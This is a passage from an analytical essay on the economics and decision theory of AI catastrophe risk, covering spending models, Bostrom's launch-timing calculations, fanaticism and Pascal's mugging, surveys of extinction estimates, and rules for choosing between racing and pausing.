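Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges around these values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

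However, the baseline result conflicts with the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, based on the $56,000 a year that he uses for consumption. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but compares the value of life with one year's consumption. Using the same period for both makes the benefit ten times smaller relative to the cost, and the best level of spending at the baseline is then zero.

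With the units corrected and the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

Cheaper safety would also restore it. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 1.4 percent of one year's American GDP and reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, which makes it about twenty times as effective per dollar as the first dollars spent in Jones's model. Neither estimate of effectiveness comes from measurement, and the answer depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

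### An exchange rate in dollars

Suppose an American agency can use its budget either to prevent $10 billion of harm from deployed AI systems, such as fraud and lost wages, or to lower the risk of a global catastrophe. How much would it have to lower the risk for the two options to be equally good?

The US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, which makes $10 billion equivalent to about 847 lives. A catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley describe would kill about 183 million Americans. Reducing its probability by 1 in 216,000 (847 divided by 183 million), or about 0.0005 percentage points, would therefore save the same number of lives in expectation. The result depends heavily on how many people are counted.

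| Who counts | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Reduction equal to $10 billion of present harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans alive now | 183 million | 1 in 216,000 |
| Everyone alive now | 5 billion | 1 in 5.9 million |
| Future generations, on Bostrom's 2013 estimate | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 12 trillion |

The choice of official values matters much less. With a value of $7 million and ten years of discounting at 7 percent, the figure in the first row becomes 1 in 65,000.

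Even someone very skeptical about superintelligence can exceed these thresholds. If a country puts q at 1 percent and d at 5 percent, and thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to race, pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. Counting only Americans alive now, this reduction is worth about $108 billion. That alone doesn't justify the pause, because the country would still have to subtract what it stood to lose if its rival won safely, along with any benefits it gave up. But it shows that a low probability of superintelligence doesn't automatically make present harms the larger concern.

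The value of a statistical life is designed for small risks of death spread over many people, so it is little help in valuing discrimination or a false arrest. An analyst who converts those harms into dollars has to decide how bad they are before making the comparison.

### When a high risk lowers the value of reducing it

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction often counts against the claim that reducing the risk is extremely valuable. People who think humanity is in great danger usually conclude the opposite. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth only 4 centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

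Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a tenth without affecting later centuries, and let v be the value of one century. If the risk is 20 percent, our chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points, but survival is worth only about 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2 percent, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just v, because later dangers will probably wipe us out anyway.

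Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A reduction of 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only half a year if it is 20 percent. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, all these figures rise, but pessimism about the risk then lowers them even more.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth only 0.4 centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 percent daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the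 time they have.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the danger soon. But he sets aside the possibility that AI will do so, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage the risks. This possibility is the most relevant to a race for superintelligence, and it can support arguments for racing as well as for restraint.

Suppose that the risk stays at 20 percent per century without superintelligence, and that a safe superintelligence would cut it to 0.1 percent. Catastrophe would then lose 4 centuries and a safe win would gain 995, so the basic model's threshold, W/(W + D), is 99.6 percent. A government with no rival, choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it, should build unless catastrophe is almost certain, so caring about future generations is not always a reason to hold back. Waiting until it was safer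 could be better than either option, though each century of waiting would carry a 20 percent risk.

Thorstad's result hardly affects the argument about people alive now, because they wouldn't live for centuries anyway. A background risk of 20 percent per century would shorten a remaining life expectancy of 40 years to about 37, so cutting this decade's risk is worth nearly as much to people alive now as it would be without the background risk.

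Fear of extinction may make people less willing to pay for safety. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who raise their estimate of extinction risk become more impatient because they expect to have less chance of enjoying later benefits. If they are purely selfish, the effect is as strong as that of an equal rise in their own risk of dying. Having children weakens the effect of a parent's own mortality risk on impatience, but not the effect of extinction risk. The model predicts how people behave and doesn't imply that they should care less about extinction. It does suggest that frightening the public could be a poor way to raise money for prevention.

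### The deaths that delay might cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a safe superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so people who call for a pause must take them into account. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction and how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose that a ten-year delay would lower the chance of extinction from 2 to 1 percent, saving 80 million people in expectation. At the current rate, about 620 million people will die in that time. The delay would increase expected deaths if superintelligence would have prevented more than about 13 percent of those 620 million. Doubt about whether superintelligence will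 arrive doesn't affect this comparison, because both the extinction risk and the prevented deaths depend on its arrival.

Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In his simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

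These limits apply to a choice between now and never. When developers can wait, the best date depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates without discounting later years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
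| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The rule behind the table is to wait as long as another year of research would save more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths would take. Under Bostrom's formula, if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is about 3 percent. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year, they should wait until it is about 6 percent if they stand to gain only 20 extra years of life.

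Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study directly. He advises moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before using the system widely. This pause differs from the one in the basic model, during which nobody builds superintelligence. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might drive development into secret military programs or let computing power build up so that later progress is more sudden.

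The old and the sick would gain more than others from an early launch because they may not survive a long delay, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors launching sooner. This argument assumes they would receive the new treatments promptly. Delay would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that treatments will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

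Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future people and what existing people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom tests a version in which extra years matter less as life gets longer, and finds that this makes waiting somewhat more attractive. But that doesn't address Haggstrom's main complaint, which is that nobody should take such a gamble for everyone without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

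In a comment thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration, even though it says it supports no particular policy. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should treat the 97 percent figure as an acceptable level of risk, because the calculation leaves out future generations, rivals and consent.

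### If AI replaced humanity

The argument for delaying AI to protect future generations has another weakness. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might continue civilization. If the AIs had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, a future full of them could be as good as a future full of humans. A strict utilitarian, who counts all well-being equally, has no reason to prefer humans just because they are human. On this view, the standard case for delay relies on a preference for our own species, and the main losses in a takeover are the lives of people who exist now. Delay may also harm those people, if AI could have cured their diseases.

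One answer is that AIs might feel nothing, in which case a universe full of them would be worth nothing. We don't need to be confident of this for the answer to matter. If the AIs' future is equally likely to be as good as ours or worthless, a takeover still destroys half the expected value of the future, and half of 10 quadrillion lives is far more than the number of people alive today.

The objection therefore needs the stronger claim that an AI future would be about as good as a human one on average, because the chance that it is better offsets the chance that it is worse. Someone who has no idea what AIs would value might accept that. But people who share a culture and an evolutionary history probably also share values that an AI could lack, which is some reason to expect an AI future to be worse by our standards. Others care about humanity and see no need to justify this on utilitarian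 grounds. They can reasonably favor delay, but they can't defend it as the result of an impartial expected-value calculation.

None of this affects Shulman and Thornley's argument, because people who are willing to pay to avoid dying would presumably pay the same amount whether or not AI replaced humanity afterward.

### The case for putting present harms first

Critics who put present harms first can accept this arithmetic and still reject the method. If an automated system wrongly cuts off welfare payments to 10,000 people, who lose $10,000 each, the total loss of $100 million equals the value of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 22 million, counting only Americans alive now. Under this method, an official could justify leaving all 10,000 without help to fund a research program that promised a slightly larger reduction. Nobody could ever check whether the program had worked, whereas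 an auditor can identify the victims and find out whether they got their money back.

The total also doesn't show who suffers or how much each person loses. It would be the same if 100 million people had lost $1 each, which would be a nuisance, but a poor family that loses $10,000 can lose its home. And the 10,000 people harmed didn't choose the system and gained nothing from it. Courts order compensation for a false arrest without asking whether the money would save more lives in a hospital, because the victim has a claim that other people who could use the money don't have.

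Giving extra weight to the worst off isn't enough to protect the victims reliably. Even if we multiply the harm to the 10,000 by ten, it equals only a 1 in 2.2 million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. To protect the victims reliably, the critics have to say that some obligations take priority over the expected value calculation. Most legal systems give some obligations this priority, at least to some extent. But if remedying every injustice always came first, a government could never spend anything on preventing pandemics.

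A developer that exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent also does them an injustice, even if no catastrophe follows. Haggstrom raises this objection. A critic who cares about the victims of a welfare system has similar reasons to care about it, and the poor would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else.

The critics have a stronger argument when they say that present harms are easier to remedy. People working on a harm they can observe learn what fails and stop doing it, but those trying to prevent an unprecedented event get much less feedback. Their programs may therefore achieve far less than promised, which is a reason to lower the estimated reduction in risk in an expected-value calculation. How far to lower it depends on how much we trust such estimates at all.

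Governments can avoid some of the conflict by making developers pay for the damage they do. If the company that supplied the welfare system has to compensate the 10,000, helping them takes nothing from the budget for preventing catastrophes.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics also worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits.

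The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another.

But the critics are mostly concerned about limited resources, such as legislators' time and foundations' money. The experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, not what officials, funders or editors did over months or years. And although members of the public can worry about both dangers at once, those who call both serious might still favor the more dramatic one if a survey asked them to divide a fixed budget.

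## Small and unreliable probabilities

If 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 12 trillion is worth as much as preventing $10 billion of harm from today's systems. Many people see a trade like that as evidence against expected value itself. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that such trades can be right however small the probability. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any sure good, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it with that probability is better than the sure good.

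### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Raising the offer doesn't help, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise, however large. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

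Pascal may have the wrong probability. If his belief in the magic had fallen as fast as the promised reward grew, as it did when he was promised money, no offer would have been good enough. He might also be just as likely to receive an enormous reward from someone else for keeping the wallet. In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

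Some of these replies are harder to use when the mugger's story involves no magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible claims about the long-term future, which everyday actions have a minuscule chance of affecting.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He concludes that the research is better, no matter how tiny the chance. He admits this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

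One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds by small steps. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with someone who has a year to live. The devil offers a 99.9 percent chance of living ten years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at slightly worse odds, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of success is below 1 in 10²¹. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse one of the trades, and Wilkinson concedes that some people will happily do so.

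He puts more weight on an argument about events that nobody can affect. Here is a version with small numbers, adapted from Kosonen's. One option creates one happy life for certain, and the other has a 2 percent chance of creating 99. Suppose that a distant planet has a 2 percent chance of containing no happy lives and a 1 percent chance of containing each number from 1 to 98, and that the risky option pays off exactly when the planet is empty. The totals for both places are then:

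| Total happy lives | Safe option | Risky option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The risky option is clearly better here, since it only moves some probability from the worst total to the best. Someone who would refuse the 2 percent gamble on its own must therefore change their choice because of a planet they can't affect. The same construction works for much smaller probabilities. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt instead of a planet, and thinks it absurd that a donor should need to consider Egyptian history.

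Fanaticism has a drawback besides letting people die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. Suppose a ticket saves 2 lives if a coin's first heads comes on flip one, 4 if it comes on flip two, 8 if it comes on flip three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic who wins any prize would rather have a new ticket and will pay to swap. Kosonen shows that a fanatic who foresees this will pay a smaller sum to prevent the swap, although they could have kept the original prize without paying anything.

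### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he says, people who face offers like the mugger's will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He rejects the usual defense of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, because people live only once and one life is too short for such gambles to even out.

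Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for selfish choices. He replies that in moral choices, so many people take gambles that even unlikely ones will eventually pay off for the world as a whole. This reply is weak for a race toward superintelligence, because humanity can go extinct only once and so can't average its results over many such gambles.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who does this becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The result also depends on how they describe the risk. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe might consist of a thousand scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. A person who ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 would dismiss every scenario, and therefore the whole danger.

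Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends the practice on the more modest ground that our evidence is often too coarse to determine a very small probability. This supports rounding down a chance of 1 in a quadrillion, but hardly one of 5 percent. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every decision theory must sometimes refuse a small risk whatever the prize, or sometimes accept almost certain disaster for a small chance of a large enough prize.

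### Current estimates of q and d

Whether this dispute matters to an AI race depends on how small the probabilities are. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

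These answers are closer to q × d than to d. If catastrophe requires superintelligence, a person who answers 10 percent and puts q at 0.5 must put d at 20 percent. Everyone who answers 10 percent or more is at or above the basic model's threshold for d, whatever their q, and some people who answer 5 percent are above it too. But respondents may also have counted disasters that don't need superintelligence, and the threshold depends on the ratio of D to W.

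Estimates of q depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a 69-year gap between the answers to similar questions in the 2023 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of experts and practiced forecasters, surveyed its panel in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. These answers imply a q of roughly 40 percent by 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg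 article, the institute also asked how likely AI is to kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. That definition includes disasters humanity would survive and excludes a loss of control that kills no one, so it doesn't match d either.

The same figure can refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, without more safeguards, at 10 percent. They defined catastrophic harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss would be a serious near-term harm, but not the catastrophe that D measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

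The estimates also depend on who answers. Portfolio reports that only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies. Some insiders are much more worried. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites a 50 percent estimate from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported estimate of 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving appeared in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which says its sample is unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a median answer between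 40 and 60 percent before it began. They had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly from the one AI Impacts used.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the researchers adds little evidence, because they probably learned from text that includes such estimates.

### The chance that one choice matters

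*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, compares worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They say an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability. Anyone who accepted this reasoning, they argue, would want to stop all AI research at once, and they suspect that most AI researchers don't want that.

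The comparison doesn't fit the basic model, where the cost of catastrophe is finite and the threshold for d is 10 percent. Researchers' views may also have changed since the article. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This result weakens the inference from what researchers want to what they believe, though it isn't an estimate of d.

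In the earlier example of a pause that a rival probably wouldn't match, one government had a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe. One person's chance can be far smaller. Suppose that a $10 billion safety program would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that each dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $1,000 then lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. That saves 0.8 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, but a follower of Monton might treat such a small chance as zero. If all 10 million donors needed to fund the program did the same, nobody would fund it, despite its 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

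The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a similar problem with seatbelts. The risk of dying on one drive is very small, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The post suggests seeing each decision to buckle up as part of a general commitment to doing so. A donor could likewise judge the whole program instead of one gift. This makes the rule less precise, since the donor has to decide what counts as the whole program. But it separates ordinary contributions from the mugger's offer, which isn't part of any larger plan with a reasonable chance of success.

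Governments deciding whether to race can therefore mostly set aside the problem of fanaticism. It arises for people who accept that the danger is very unlikely but still justify large sacrifices by the number of future lives at stake.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways of supporting a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid from a tested theory, but no such theory predicts how superintelligence would behave. That leaves personal judgment, which they think is too weak a basis for burdensome restrictions.

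A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose a tournament penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who gives 1 percent to events that have a 1 in 10,000 chance loses, on average, about 0.0001 points more per question than someone who gives the correct probability. For someone who gives 60 percent to a fair coin landing heads, the extra loss is 0.01, a hundred times as much. Skill on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is a hundred times too high.

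AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some criticism of its surveys by noting that four differently worded questions about extreme outcomes produced similar answers in 2023, with three medians of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one question's wording, though consistent answers can still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, was 0.38 percent.

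A better reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If D is 9, racing against a rival that pauses makes sense only if d is below 10 percent, so a government that races is acting as though d is that low. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is reasonable, but it applies to a state-funded race as well as to a ban, since both expose people to risks they may reject.

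In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on these probabilities. They recommend measures that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, many of which would be useful whatever d is. These measures are a sensible place to start, but a government that adopts them still has to decide whether to race.

### Using a range of probabilities

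A government that distrusts any single estimate can use a range. Suppose it thinks d could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 and has no basis for weighting the values within that range. The calculations below extend the basic model and do not come from published papers. With W = L = 1, D = 9 and q = 1, the expected values are as follows.

| | Race | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival pauses | −2 to 0.8 | 0 |
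| Rival races | −2.7 to −0.18 | −3.4 to −1.16 |

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if d is below 0.1 and worse if it is above, so the range doesn't determine which choice is best. Against a rival that races, racing is better by at least 0.7 at every value of d. The ranges for the two choices overlap, but this doesn't change the ranking because the same unknown d applies to both.

The government could break the deadlock by picking the option with the better worst case. If the rival will pause, the worst case is −2 for racing and 0 for pausing, so the government should pause. If it fears that the rival will race, the worst case is −2.7 for racing and −3.4 for pausing, so it should race. In this model, the worst-case rule leads to the same choice as ordinary expected value with d set at the top of its range. No other value in the range affects the choice, so whoever sets the top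 has great influence over the result.

Another cautious rule minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. If the government has no idea what its rival will do, its regret from racing could reach 2, if the rival pauses and d is 0.3. Its regret from pausing could reach only 0.98, if the rival races and d is 0.02. This rule therefore favors pausing, whereas the worst-case rule favors racing, so a government that has resolved to be cautious must still choose between the two rules.

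### Aversion to risk

Some people would refuse a gamble with a positive expected value because they dislike the risk itself. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows this. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A simple function for a risk-averse person is the square of the probability.

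In the basic model with q = 1, racing while the rival pauses leads either to catastrophe, worth −9, or, with probability 1 − d, to a safe win, worth 10 more. Squaring the probability of a safe win gives racing a risk-weighted value of −9 + 10(1 − d)², which is zero when d is about 5.1 percent. Squaring therefore roughly halves the threshold at which pausing becomes the best reply to a pause.

Risk aversion also makes q, the probability of superintelligence, matter. If q falls to 10 percent, the threshold for d drops to about 0.55 percent. At d = 2 percent, a risk-averse government should race if superintelligence is certain and pause if it is only 10 percent likely. In the second case, the government treats its 9.8 percent chance of a safe win as only about 1 percent, and its 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe as 0.4 percent. Doubt had the opposite effect on the leader who ignored any chance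 below 5 percent, who chose to race. Doubt about superintelligence leaves the choice unchanged only for someone who weights probabilities in proportion to their size.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends these preferences against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Briggs adds that anyone else loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. In the race, for example, a risk-averse government can't cancel q and has to estimate it.

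### Keeping the choice open

Creating superintelligence may be irreversible, but a government can end a pause whenever it likes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that d is 0.02 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.3, for an average of 0.076. For a government that is sure to arrive first, racing now has an expected value of 0.24. If it waits until researchers discover which value is right, it can race only if d is 0.02, for a gain of 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, more than racing now, even though the average d is below the threshold for racing.

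This is still essentially an expected value calculation, with an added option that the one-shot model leaves out. Jones cites a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if the harm it causes is irreversible.

Losing to a rival may be irreversible as well. If the rival builds superintelligence during the delay, the government's expected value is about −1.61. Waiting is therefore better than racing only if the chance of the rival doing so is below about 18 percent. Researchers must also learn something from the delay in time. Richards and colleagues expect clear warning signs, such as fully automated mines, power plants and chip factories, before AI could do without people. If researchers could measure the danger only by studying an existing superintelligence, a pause before building one would be worth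 much less.

### Conclusions that survive a change of rule

In the basic model, if a rival is certain to race, racing is the best reply under every rule discussed here except one that ignores the stakes as too unlikely. Even a very risk-averse government should prefer racing, because it turns some losses into wins without making catastrophe more likely. But if a second racer adds enough danger, all of these rules can favor pausing. Changing the attitude to risk can't replace evidence about how much danger a second racer adds.

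A mutual pause is also better than a mutual race for any government that is neutral or averse to risk, as long as W equals L and the government doesn't round the danger down to zero. The pause is worth 0, while the race offers equal chances of winning and losing plus some chance of catastrophe. A government that can't say whether d is 2 or 30 percent can still know that it wants a treaty, if the treaty is enforceable enough and not too burdensome.

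The rules disagree most about how much trust a government needs before it pauses alone.

| Rule | Race if the rival's chance of racing, b, is above |
| --- | --- |
| Expected value, d = 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Worst case, d from 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Risk-weighted, d = 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Least regret, d from 0.02 to 0.3 | No threshold: race only if the rival is certain to |

If inspections lowered b to 25 percent, as the clean report did in the earlier example, all four rules would favor pausing. Governments could therefore act on the same inspection report even if they had different attitudes to risk and no agreed estimate of d.
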